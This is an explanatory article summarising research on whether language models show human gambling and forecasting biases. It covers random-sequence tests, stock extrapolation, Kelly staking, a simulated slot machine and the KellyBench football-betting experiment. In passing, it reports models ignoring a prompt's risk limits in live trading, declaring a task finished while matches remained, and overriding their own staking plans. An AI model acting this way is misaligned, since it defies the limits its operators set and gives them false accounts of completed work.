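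|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 50% | 35% |

In a random list, "yes" would follow "yes" about half the time, so all three models switched too often. The averaging problem that Miller and Sanjurjo found is too small to explain this, since it amounts to about half a percentage point when looking at one preceding answer in a list of 100. With the shorter prompt "yes or no", the figures in the last column fell to between 6% and 28%. But that prompt did not ask for randomness, so a model that alternated was not making a mistake.

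The single answers have a different bias. GPT-4 Turbo could write a list that was about half "yes", but when it gave only one answer, that answer was almost always "yes". When requests are separate, a model has no access to its earlier answers and cannot balance them, so only the lists can reveal a gambler's fallacy.

Vidler and Walsh checked whether how often "yes" and "no" appear on the web could explain the single answers. In their largest sample of full web pages, "no" appeared 361,777 times and "yes" 47,107 times, so models that copied those frequencies would have said "no" most of the time. The comparison is rough, since "no" also appears in phrases such as "no money", but it doesn't support the idea that the preference for "yes" came straight from word counts.

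Studies comparing models with people disagree. Vidler and Walsh cite a 2024 study by Harrison, who found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's random numbers were less repetitive and less sequential than people's. They also cite another study in which models were more biased than people. In their own tests, most of the models' sequences differed from truly random ones, but GPT-4o mini's single answers lacked some of the patterns that people show.

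### Choosing at stated odds

In the coin tests, the model has to imitate a simple probability. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a summary of research at the AI company Kensho, describes a version where the probability follows from the numbers in a story. Someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to fill in the colour of the marble drawn. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each word as the next one in the sentence, rather than asking it to state one. The probability of "red" should have been 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

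They scored each model on how far its probabilities were from the correct ones, so zero was perfect. The six original models scored between 0.40 and 0.50. Always choosing the more numerous colour would have scored 0.47, and assigning probabilities at random would have scored 0.27, better than all six. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off always chose the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose whichever colour came first in the sentence.

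Choosing red every time is the best strategy for guessing correctly as often as possible. It is an error only if the choices are supposed to vary as the marbles would. Recent models made almost no errors in Jhang's base-rate results, which suggests that a model can calculate a chance well even if its choices don't reflect it. Asking for a number is therefore a better way to get a model's forecast than asking for a winner. Treating the model's confidence in the word it chooses as the chance of winning would make slight favourites look nearly certain to win, the opposite of a longshot bias.

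Kensho's researchers found that much of this concentration on one answer appeared after instruction tuning, so it is hard to attribute to anything bettors wrote.

### Predicting the next outcome

Writing a random sequence is a different task from predicting one. Writing too few streaks loses nobody any money, unlike betting that black is due. People who make one of these errors often make the other, but a model need not.

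In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian told GPT-4o mini that a coin, which might not be fair, had landed on one side in 70 of 100 flips. Half of the prompts gave only the totals, and the other half listed every flip. When asked for the next flip, the model nearly always predicted the side that had come up more often. This is the right answer for a coin of unknown fairness, and the opposite of expecting the other side to catch up.

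When asked to predict the next ten flips, GPT-4o mini chose the more common side 81% of the time. With balls drawn from a bag, the figure was 84%. The best strategy is to choose the more common side every time. People often make 70% of their predictions for an outcome that happens 70% of the time, a habit called probability matching. If the true chance is 70%, the best strategy gets seven out of ten right on average and probability matching gets 5.8. GPT-4o mini's coin predictions would get 6.2, which is between the two. The model also miscounted the flips when it saw them one by one, so it may have been making a fairly good choice from the wrong totals.

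Zaroukian's test can't properly detect the gambler's fallacy because the coin might be weighted. Bini and colleagues asked about the fallacy directly, and the four large models they tested, including a version of GPT-4, avoided it every time. But when Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-4 for random flips, it avoided long runs, which is consistent with the fallacy. Perhaps it had learned the textbook answer but did not apply it when writing a sequence. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, so this comparison is only suggestive.

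Ayton and Fischer's experiment suggests a better test for inheritance. Researchers could show a model a list of reds and blacks from a fair wheel and, in a separate conversation, a list of a player's correct and incorrect guesses about the same wheel. Both lists would follow the same pattern and end in a streak. The model would then estimate the chance of one more repeat. The right answer is the same for both lists, since guesses about a fair wheel are right or wrong at random. A model that had absorbed human habits would rate a repeat as less likely for the wheel and more likely for the player. A general tendency to continue patterns, or to break them, would move both answers in the same direction.

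### Following trends in stock returns

The most detailed comparison of how people and a model respond to streaks comes from the stock market, where forecasting a share from its recent returns is much like forecasting a team from its recent results. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) used 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017 on a website called Forcerank. In each contest, people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do the following week. The researchers gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weekly returns of the same ten shares, without the companies' names, and asked it for a ranking.

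They then measured how each week's return affected the rankings. The table shows how far a share rose in the ranking of ten when its return in a given week was ten percentage points higher. The last column shows the corresponding change in the share's actual return in the week that people and the model were forecasting.

| When the higher return occurred | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking | Actual next return (percentage points) |
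|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | up 1.3 places | up 3.9 places | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| One week earlier | up 0.2 places | up 0.3 places | −0.3 |
| Two weeks earlier | up 0.2 places | up 0.2 places | −0.4 |

Both people and GPT-4o expected recent winners to keep winning, but actual returns tended to reverse slightly. That reversal came from the earlier weeks. The latest week's return, which both weighted by far the most, had no clear effect on the next return. They therefore erred mainly by relying on a nearly useless number, and less by predicting the opposite of what usually happened.

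Chen and colleagues also combined the weekly effects into a single measure of extrapolation, the overall response to past returns multiplied by one minus the rate at which older weeks keep their influence. The measure is highest for forecasters who react strongly and mostly to the latest week. GPT-4o scored 38.0 and people scored 12.2.

This threefold difference probably exaggerates how much more biased the model was. People could read the news and knew which companies they were ranking, and past returns explained only 4.3% of the variation in their rankings. GPT-4o saw only past returns, which explained 35.3% of the variation in its rankings. It had to use those returns somehow, but it could have used them to predict reversals. The fact that it didn't is revealing, though the size of its response is harder to interpret. Adding data on each company's size, earnings and debts barely changed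 the weight GPT-4o put on the latest week, but people still had more information.

Other details do not match the human pattern. People reacted about twice as strongly to a loss in the latest week as to a gain, whereas GPT-4o reacted more strongly to recent gains. Its rankings also changed little when the researchers described the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow. If GPT-4o had learned specifically from investors' talk about rising shares, the new label should have changed its rankings more. The model seems to extrapolate recent trends in financial figures whatever they measure.

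Another experiment used artificial series, so the correct answer was known. GPT-4o saw 12 monthly market returns and predicted whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. The researchers generated the series with seven levels of persistence, from 0.9, where high returns usually follow high returns, to −0.9, where high and low returns alternate. If one month's return is a percentage point above average, the total for the next six months should be 4.2 points higher than usual at a persistence of 0.9, unaffected at zero and 0.2 points lower at −0.9. The weight GPT-4o gave the latest return hardly changed, from 6.6 at a persistence of 0.9 to 6.4 at zero and 5.9 at −0.9.

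Chen and colleagues describe the model as similar to people, who also overreact more when a series is less persistent. But any forecaster who reacts the same way to every series will overreact most to the least persistent ones, so the result may mean only that GPT-4o paid little attention to how the series behaved. The large models in Bini and colleagues' forecasting task did better, at least when forecasting one step ahead.

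Changing the prompt helped a little. With real market returns, the weight on the latest month was 9.2 for the standard prompt and 7.6 when the researchers told the model to apply a suitable statistical model. It fell to 6.2 when they explained that investors wrongly expect trends to continue and asked the model to consider a reversal. A general instruction to avoid human biases had little effect. Extrapolation was not unique to one company's model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed very similar extrapolation to GPT-4o, and their forecasts correlated with its forecasts at 0.74 and 0.67.

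Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for individual shares and asked for a figure that the next return would have a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Actual returns exceeded it 19% of the time. Although its average forecast was too optimistic, GPT-4o underestimated the chance of a very large gain, which people who love longshots overestimate.

A similar experiment would work for sport. Researchers could give a model the last ten results of two unnamed teams and ask for a forecast, then reorder one team's results so that they end with a winning streak and ask again. The change in the forecast would show how much weight the model gives to recent form. Researchers would then need to compare that change with the results that followed similar streaks in real matches, because some of that weight is justified.

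### Home sides and famous teams

Bettors on American football are also drawn more to strong teams than to home teams. Only 47.7% of the bets that Paul and colleagues studied were on the home side. They estimate that a home team favoured by seven points attracts about 57% of the bets, and a visiting team favoured by seven about 72%. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach found a similar preference for favourites in basketball, which grew with the point spread. Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach also conclude, in *Bettor Biases and the ‘Home-Underdog’ Bias in the NFL*, that bettors clearly tend to back the best teams.

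Bookmakers can profit from these preferences. Levitt (2002) analysed prices and bets from one American football season and argued that bookmakers predict games better than bettors do, and set prices to exploit bettors' biases. Paul and colleagues point out that the bets he studied came from a contest with a single entry fee, where no money depended on any individual pick. But they also found very uneven betting in their own data from real bookmakers.

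Dmochowski calculates how uneven betting affects a bookmaker's profit. Suppose 70% of the money is on one side of a spread bet at the usual American price, where a bettor risks $1.10 to win $1. If each side wins half the time, the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of the money, the same as with balanced betting. If the bookmaker moves the spread so that the popular side wins only 48% of the time, the profit rises to 6.1%. The extra profit requires both a popular side and a shifted spread, so a team can be popular and still be priced accurately.

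Fans' writing is a more likely source of bias in a model than betting prices are. Fans write most about their own team, and famous clubs have more fans, so there should be more enthusiastic text about those clubs. But rival fans also write about famous clubs, often less enthusiastically.

There is little evidence on models, and the forecasting experiments described so far do not isolate these biases. In the 2026 World Cup study, the models had the teams' names and could look up the odds, so we can't tell how much a famous name influenced their forecasts. In KellyBench, a betting experiment discussed in the next section, one model overrated home sides.

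The order in which teams are listed could easily produce a false result. Football fixtures normally list the home side first, so a model like GPT-4.1 mini, which almost always chose the first colour in Kensho's test, could appear to favour home teams. American schedules usually list the visitors first, so the same tendency would look like a bias against home teams. Researchers should ask about each match in both orders and state separately which team is at home.

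Even then, a preference for home sides is an error only if it exceeds the real advantage of playing at home. If home sides win 45% of matches and a model's forecasts average 48%, researchers would need about 2,500 matches for the gap to be three times its standard error.

Researchers could test for a bias toward famous teams by giving the model two teams' recent results and player statistics, first without names and then with them. A famous name also carries real information about a club, such as its wealth and squad depth, so the researchers would have to check whether adding the names made the forecasts more accurate. If the names raised famous clubs' predicted chances of winning but made those predictions less accurate, the model would be overrating those clubs.

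A simpler test is to change the language of the question. The chance that Spain beats Portugal is the same whether someone asks in Spanish or in Portuguese. If a model consistently gave each team a better chance in that team's language, it would be showing a national bias, and researchers could detect it before the match. The test would compare two answers about the same match, so it would need far fewer matches than one based on results.

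## What do language models do when they choose their own stakes?

A bettor has to decide how much to stake as well as which outcome to back. Someone with accurate forecasts can still go broke by staking too much, and asking a model for probabilities will not reveal this weakness. To test for it, researchers give a model some money, usually imaginary, and let it bet over many rounds. These experiments also give a model the chance to chase losses, which means continuing to bet, or betting more, to win back earlier losses.

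### How much should a bettor stake?

In 1956, John Kelly worked out which stake makes a bankroll grow fastest over a long series of bets. Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r per unit staked, so that r is the decimal odds minus one. The Kelly fraction, the share of the bankroll to stake, is

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

At even money, r is 1. If the chance of winning is 55%, the formula gives 0.55 − 0.45, so the bettor should stake 10% of the bankroll. If a bet offers no average profit, the formula gives zero or less and the bettor should not bet.

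This bet earns an average of 10% of the stake, so it might seem that a bigger stake is always better. But each result multiplies the bankroll, and a win doesn't fully repair a loss of the same percentage. With stakes of 10%, a win and a loss turn £100 into £110 and then £99. This is what happens to £100 after 55 wins and 45 losses, in any order:

| Share of bankroll staked each time | Final bankroll |
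|---|---|
| 2.5% | £124 |
| 10% (Kelly) | £165 |
| 20% | £99 |
| 30% | £20 |

A bettor who stakes 30% loses most of the money despite being right about the chances.

The formula also assumes that the bettor knows p. If the true chance is 50%, someone who stakes 10% each time will have £61 left after 50 wins and 50 losses, while someone who stakes a quarter of that will have £97. Many professionals stake only part of the Kelly fraction for this reason.

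Overrating longshots is expensive under this rule. The cautious model described earlier treated a 5% chance as 8.7%. At fair odds of 20, a bettor who believed that figure would stake 3.9% of the bankroll on a bet with no average profit. After 5 wins and 95 losses, £100 would become £37.

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed their trading system's Polymarket forecasts under different staking rules. Staking $10 on each of 58 trades lost 10.7% of the money. Dividing the same $580 among those trades in proportion to their apparent advantage (the forecast minus the price) lost 55.5%, because some of the trades with the largest apparent advantage rested on the worst forecasts. Overall, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

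The full system kept only 42 trades. These lost 4.7% with $10 stakes and gained 15.9% with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly fraction. Kelly staking may have helped by putting less money on longshots. When a forecast is five percentage points above the price, the Kelly fraction is 50% for a contract at 90 cents but less than 6% for one at 10 cents. With so few trades, a handful of results could change which staking method did better.

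### A slot machine that favours the house

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, let six models play a simulated slot machine. They use "addiction-like" to describe the models' behaviour and do not suggest that a model feels craving. In the version for NeurIPS 2026, each model started a game with $100 and played until it chose to stop or went bankrupt. Each spin had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of the stake. The Kelly fraction was therefore negative, and the best choice was to stop at once.

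Each model played 1,600 games in which every stake was $10 and 1,600 in which it could choose any stake from $5 to $100.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stakes | Bankrupt, own stakes | Average spins, $10 stakes | Average spins, own stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
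| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Part of this gap follows from the size of the bets. At $10 a spin, a player needs at least ten losses to go bankrupt, and no model averaged ten spins, but a model that chooses its own stake can lose everything on one spin. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet, which can't be loss chasing because the model hadn't lost anything yet.

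Lee and colleagues therefore ran games with the same maximum stake, from $10 to $70, in both versions. In one version, the model had to stake the maximum or stop. In the other, it could stake any amount up to the maximum. Across three models, bankruptcy was 7 to 45 percentage points more common on average when the model chose its own stakes, even though those stakes were smaller.

Models often turned down the large compulsory stakes, which explains some of the difference. When the stake was $70, GPT-4o mini bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after a first loss. Gemini gives a better comparison because it bet in every game at that stake. It went bankrupt in 20% of the 50 games with the compulsory stake and 62% of the 50 games in which it chose its own stakes.

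Another experiment, with Llama alone, added one freedom at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average spins | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 100% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 100% |

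Llama went bankrupt most often under the rules that led to its smallest stakes. It lost its money because it kept playing, and anyone who never stops playing a game like this will eventually lose everything. The option of a smaller bet may have made it look safe to continue. After losing $70 under the first rule, Llama had to either stop or risk its last $30 on the next spin, but when it could choose a new stake, it could risk much less.

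### Is this loss chasing?

Continuing to bet after a loss fits part of the definition. Lee and colleagues also report that models bet more aggressively after losing, measured by the share of its balance that a model bets. After one loss, that share rose by an average of 58% when models chose their stakes and 10% when every stake was $10.

No model could raise a compulsory $10 stake, so the 10% rise in the share of the balance bet comes entirely from the balance shrinking after a loss. A $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11.1% of $90. The effect is larger for larger bets. If a model bets 37% of its balance, loses and bets the same amount again, the share rises by 58%.

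The measure also counts any fall in the share as zero, so random variation looks like chasing. A model that randomly bet either 10% or 20% of its balance each time would show an average rise of 25%. Random variation may also account for some of the 28% rise that models showed after a win. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the mechanical effect and interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss, which is a safer description than loss chasing.

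The models' explanations offer some support. When the models chose their own stakes, five of the six used words about recovering or winning back money more often after losses, by 5 to 18 percentage points. But a keyword search can't distinguish a plan to win money back from a warning against trying. In one response that Lee and colleagues list as an example of loss recovery, GPT-4.1 mini mentioned the temptation to raise its bet after three losses and then explained why doing so was dangerous.

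It is also unclear how closely this matches human behaviour, because no people played the same game. Not all human gamblers bet more after a loss. At the roulette table that Croson and Sundali studied, more players increased their number of bets after a win than after a loss.

### Prompts and self-set goals

The prompts may have encouraged the models to play like gamblers. They described a slot machine in a casino, and Lee and colleagues added up to five elements: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint of a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. When the four models in this analysis chose their own stakes, their bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of these additions to 59.0% with all five.

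The comparison of three models at equal maximum stakes used all five prompt additions. With the plain prompt, two of those models never went bankrupt at any maximum, whoever chose the stake. The results therefore show how some models can behave under strong encouragement, but are weaker evidence of how they behave by default.

Setting a target had the clearest effect. Lee and colleagues tested this in an investment game, where models could leave with their balance or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. Asking models to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while asking them to maximise their reward made no difference. The effect of a target was large for GPT-4o mini, which went bankrupt in 50% of games instead of 16%, but negligible for Gemma.

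A target can make a risky gamble sensible, although setting such a target in a game that loses money on average is a mistake. In the version of the game given to Llama and Gemma, one gamble returned 1.8 times the stake half the time. Someone who had $100 and needed $180 would have a 50% chance of success if they bet it all at once. Betting $10 at a time would lower that chance to about one in eight, because the average losses would build up.

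When the prompt asked the models to set a target, they also raised it during play in 25% to 37% of games, counting only explicitly stated goals. A player who keeps raising the target has no natural stopping point, and this resembles problem gambling more closely than the changes in stake do.

Language models went bankrupt less often in slot-machine games with self-chosen stakes of up to $70 when they were told that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. The bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Without this information, Gemini and Gemma had apparently failed to infer that they should stop, or to act on it. Llama often kept playing even when told that stopping was best.

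All six models were released in 2024 or 2025, and all were small or low-cost at the time. Llama, which has the most striking results, is one of the smallest. The study can't show whether today's strongest models would behave the same way.

### What the internal evidence adds

Llama and Gemma are open models, so Lee and colleagues could also examine their activations. They used each model's activations just before a decision to train a statistical program to predict how boldly the model would bet. After allowing for the balance and the round, the program accounted for 17% of the variation in Gemma's slot-machine bets and 11% in Llama's. This is a fairly weak correlation, and pushing the activations in the direction the program relied on did not change the stakes.

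A different direction did change the bets. The researchers computed it as the average difference in activations between rounds in which a model had bet boldly for its situation and rounds in which it had bet cautiously. Adding this direction raised the bets, and removing it lowered the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8% for Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% for Llama.

This intervention is evidence that the direction influences the stake. But any model that chooses stakes must have some internal activity that affects them, so finding such activity does not show whether the model was trying to recover its losses or whether the tendency came from gamblers' writing.

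### A season of football betting

A good enough forecaster can make money betting on football, but nobody can beat Lee and colleagues' slot machine. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. The models had past results back to 1993, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and they could write and run their own forecasting programs. They had to bet at least a penny on every matchday. They were told to grow their bankroll as much as possible over the long term, which is the goal of Kelly staking.

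| Model | Average return on bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Log loss compared with market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the whole bankroll. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the market, so their forecasts were less accurate. Without an advantage, the right stake was the smallest one allowed. One GPT-5.4 run reached this conclusion and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays.

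Stake size largely determines how much an unskilled bettor loses. The odds included an overround of 5.3%, which costs an unskilled bettor about 5% of each stake. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets on average. Over that many bets, an unskilled bettor would expect to lose about 6% of the bankroll by staking 1% of it each time, and 25% by staking 5%.

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many did not use it. In nine runs, the models had no principled rule for sizing their bets, and in seven they wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it. Claude Opus 4.6 used Kelly staking, usually betting 15% to 25% of the Kelly fraction. GPT-5.4 discussed it at length, then staked flat percentages of its bankroll and lost slightly less than Claude. Failing to use Kelly staking therefore does not explain the losses by itself.

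A good staking rule doesn't make up for a bad forecast. In one Claude run, the season opened with newly promoted Burnley at home to the champions, Manchester City. Burnley's odds of 8.0 implied a 12.5% chance of winning, or 11.8% without the bookmaker's margin, but Claude's program gave them 40.1%. The Kelly stake for that forecast is 32% of the bankroll, and Claude bet a quarter of that, £17 out of £220. It also bet on a draw and on a low-scoring match, and lost 13% of its money on the first day.

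Grady and colleagues report that in 22 of the 25 runs, the models systematically misjudged draws or longshots. The count combines two kinds of error and does not give their direction, so the errors may not be the favourite–longshot bias, although they resemble it. The forecasts also came mostly from programs the models had written, not from the models' own impressions of the teams. Claude traced a similar opening-day loss to a program that relied too much on how often home sides win in general.

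The season may have made some programs look worse. It had 82 draws, nearly two standard deviations below the historical average of 97. GLM-5 gave every match a 25% chance of a draw, which is close to the historical rate but would have been too high that year. It also overrated home sides, which won only about 30% of the matches in which it gave them a 40% chance. GLM-5 described both problems in its notes but did not correct them.

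### Could people do better?

Grady and colleagues gave two people a week each to build a forecasting model. One, with two years' experience modelling football, gained 5.1% over 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to sports betting, lost 4.3% over 140 bets. The Dixon–Coles model, a well-known statistical method from 1997, lost 15.4%. Both people beat every AI model's average. The paper remarks that the Dixon–Coles model also outperformed every AI model, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

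One season is weak evidence of skill. The experienced modeller's own probabilities gave that strategy a 38% chance of losing money. Three of the AI runs also made much larger profits than either person.

The strategies differed more clearly in quality. Experts from betting funds helped write a 52-point marking scheme, which covered staking, changes in team strength and protection against false discoveries. The experienced modeller scored 73.1% and Claude, the best of the AI models, scored 26.5%. Claude was evidently capable of a better strategy than the one it chose unaided, because when the researchers showed it the marking scheme, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss fell to 0.7% over three runs.

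The models may have had an unfair advantage because their training data extended past the end of the season. GPT-5.4 even recalled the score of the Burnley match, although it then followed its program's recommendation. The researchers had threatened to disqualify any model that did not follow a rules-based strategy. If training data about the season influenced the bets, the models' real ability would be even lower than the results suggest. No KellyBench results for newer models appear to have been published.

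A live trial with older models had a similar outcome. In Prediction Arena, which Wang and colleagues summarise, six models each traded with $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days, and all lost between 16% and 31%. The models often did not follow the prompt's advice about limiting risk, and only the limits in the trading software held.

### Play money and experimental markets

Models can match their stakes to their confidence in simpler settings. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics questions correctly. The three predicting models started with a million imaginary coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even money. Their predictions were right 74% of the time when they staked up to 1,000 coins and 99% of the time when they staked at least 40,000.

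The link between larger stakes and greater accuracy overstates how well the models judged individual bets. Their accuracy rose from 75% in the first of four rounds to 87% in the last, while their average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round. Stakes and accuracy would therefore have risen together even if the models had spread their money evenly within each round. A fairer test would compare stakes within a round, as shares of the bankroll.

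No model lost money in any round of the nine runs, so the experiment could not reveal loss chasing, but it did reveal other errors. In one run, the model staked only one coin on each prediction in the first round, which was far too little for such favourable bets. In three runs, the models staked about 0.2% more than they had, probably because they added up their bets incorrectly.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studied a market that often produces price bubbles among people. Traders could hold cash at 5% interest or buy an asset that paid an average of 0.7 units per round, which made it worth 0.7/0.05, or 14 units. In markets of 20 copies of the same model, prices typically stayed within one unit of this value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They were off by about four units for Grok-2 and five for GPT-3.5. The average price in the human markets was off by about 21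 units.

Prices don't show how much of its cash each model risked, so they are only indirect evidence about stakes. They suggest that a model can be trained on a lot of text about bubbles without creating bubbles when it trades. But the instructions contained everything needed to calculate the asset's value, and sports bettors rarely have such complete information.

### Loss chasing or failure to follow a plan?

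During one KellyBench run, Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. It had been garbling its commands for some time, and one of the faulty commands placed the bet. The same bet by a person after a bad season would look like a desperate attempt to recover. Kimi had already written a correct function for Kelly staking but never managed to use it.

Many other large errors in KellyBench were in execution. In 13 runs, the models used the betting tools incorrectly, and in eight they declared the season over while matches remained. In its one profitable run, Gemini calculated its stakes from a fixed £200 instead of its current bankroll, so the stakes did not grow as it won.

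A few decisions look more like a gambler's. In another run, Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet. One Gemini run lowered its standards until it accepted bets on which it expected to lose up to 10% of its stake on average. A GLM-5 run more than doubled its money, then lost all the profit by backing underdogs in the last fifteen matchdays, although it was risking winnings more than chasing losses.

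The stronger models sometimes cut their stakes instead of chasing losses. After a series of losses, one Claude run lowered its stakes from 25% of the Kelly fraction to 15%, and a GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets when its results showed no advantage over the market. These are individual runs, but they show that losing money does not reliably make a model bet more.

A model's bets can also contradict its own probability estimates without it having lost anything. The blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* describes a test with a 1,024-sided die. Models had to choose, without reasoning first, between a bet that paid 50 if the roll was prime and a bet that paid a varying amount if it was not. The chance of a prime is 16.8%, so the non-prime bet is better whenever it pays more than about 10. The models estimated this chance fairly well when asked directly. But Claude Sonnet 4 kept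 choosing the non-prime bet until it paid almost nothing, while GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 chose the prime bet too readily.

A cleaner test for loss chasing would give a model the same balance after different histories. The balance would have risen from $40 to $70 in one conversation and fallen from $100 to $70 in another. The model would then choose a stake for an even-money bet with a stated 55% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is $7 in both cases, because the formula does not use past results. Software would place the bet so that a garbled command could not affect the result.

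If the model staked more after falling to $70, the mechanical rise in Lee and colleagues' measure could not explain the increase. The researchers would also need to ask the model to estimate its chance of winning, because it might raise its stake under the gambler's fallacy, thinking a win was due. If it still put the chance at 55%, it would be chasing its losses.

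## Do these biases come from the training text?

Huang and colleagues reasonably assume that human writing is full of cognitive biases, but it also contains race results, statistical models and articles explaining why longshots are bad value. In pretraining, a model learns to continue all of it. The most likely continuation is a tip after "my bet of the day" and a table of results after "win rates by starting price". We therefore can't tell which way a model's forecasts will lean just from knowing that people wrote its training text.

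### Five routes to the same error

Suppose a model gives an outsider a 4% chance of winning when the true chance is 2%. This error has at least five possible explanations, each with different predictions.

The model may have learned to imitate biased judgments, such as previews that exaggerate outsiders' chances. If so, it should overrate outsiders even when it isn't shown the odds and the runners don't appear in its training text, because it has learned a general way of judging rather than facts about particular horses. The error should also be larger in sports where writers tend to overrate outsiders.

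The model may instead have copied odds that already contain the bias. Its error should then follow the market's, so it should be large in European football and close to zero for Polymarket's sports contracts, where prices show no longshot bias. Hiding the team's name should remove the error if the model was recalling the team's usual odds, and blocking web search should remove it if the model was looking them up.

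Human raters may have introduced the error in later training by preferring answers that give outsiders a chance. If so, the error should be smaller or absent before the model is trained on their ratings, and should vary depending on who the raters are.

Caution, the pull towards 50% described earlier, should produce the same error for rain as for racing. Noise can have a similar effect near 0% or 100%. If a model's estimates of a 1% chance miss by three points in either direction but can't go below zero, it will answer 4% half the time and 0% the other half, averaging 2%. This error should shrink as the model's answers become more consistent.

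Finally, the prompt may have triggered the error, as in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine games. If so, the error should change when the researcher rewords the prompt.

These routes can combine. A prompt that mentions a casino can bring out gamblers' habits only if the model has already learned them.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining*, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two models with public training data. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant. T5's developers had used Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks.

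The researchers first tuned each model three times on its own instruction data, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values and the order of the examples. They then swapped the data, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu, again with three seeds, for a total of twelve tuned models. They measured 32 biases in each model, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. The other two were the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true).

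Changing only the seed considerably changed the scores for some biases. The three runs of OLMo on Tulu scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight. Averaging the three seeds gave steadier results, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. When they grouped the models by pretraining, models in different groups were 12% farther apart on average than models in the same group. When they grouped them by instruction data, the difference was 4%. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but neither grouping separated the models well. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, pretraining scored 0.10 and instruction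 data 0.03.

The same pattern appeared in six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the division by pretraining would fit the results best by chance one time in ten.

The overall pattern also conceals differences between biases, as these averages over three seeds show:

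| Bias | OLMo, Tulu | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias clearly varied with pretraining, since all six OLMo runs scored below zero and all six T5 runs scored above it. But loss aversion, which is closer to a bettor's decisions, varied with the instruction data, since every run trained on Tulu scored higher than every run trained on Flan. With 32 biases tested, one split like this could be chance, and the developers' own version of OLMo scored −0.02 even though it was also trained on Tulu. Still, a betting bias may not follow the average pattern across these 32 biases.

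Even where pretraining made the difference, the experiment can't show that the text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, either of which could affect their biases. The 32 biases include neither betting-market anomalies nor the gambler's fallacy.

### How tuning can strengthen a bias

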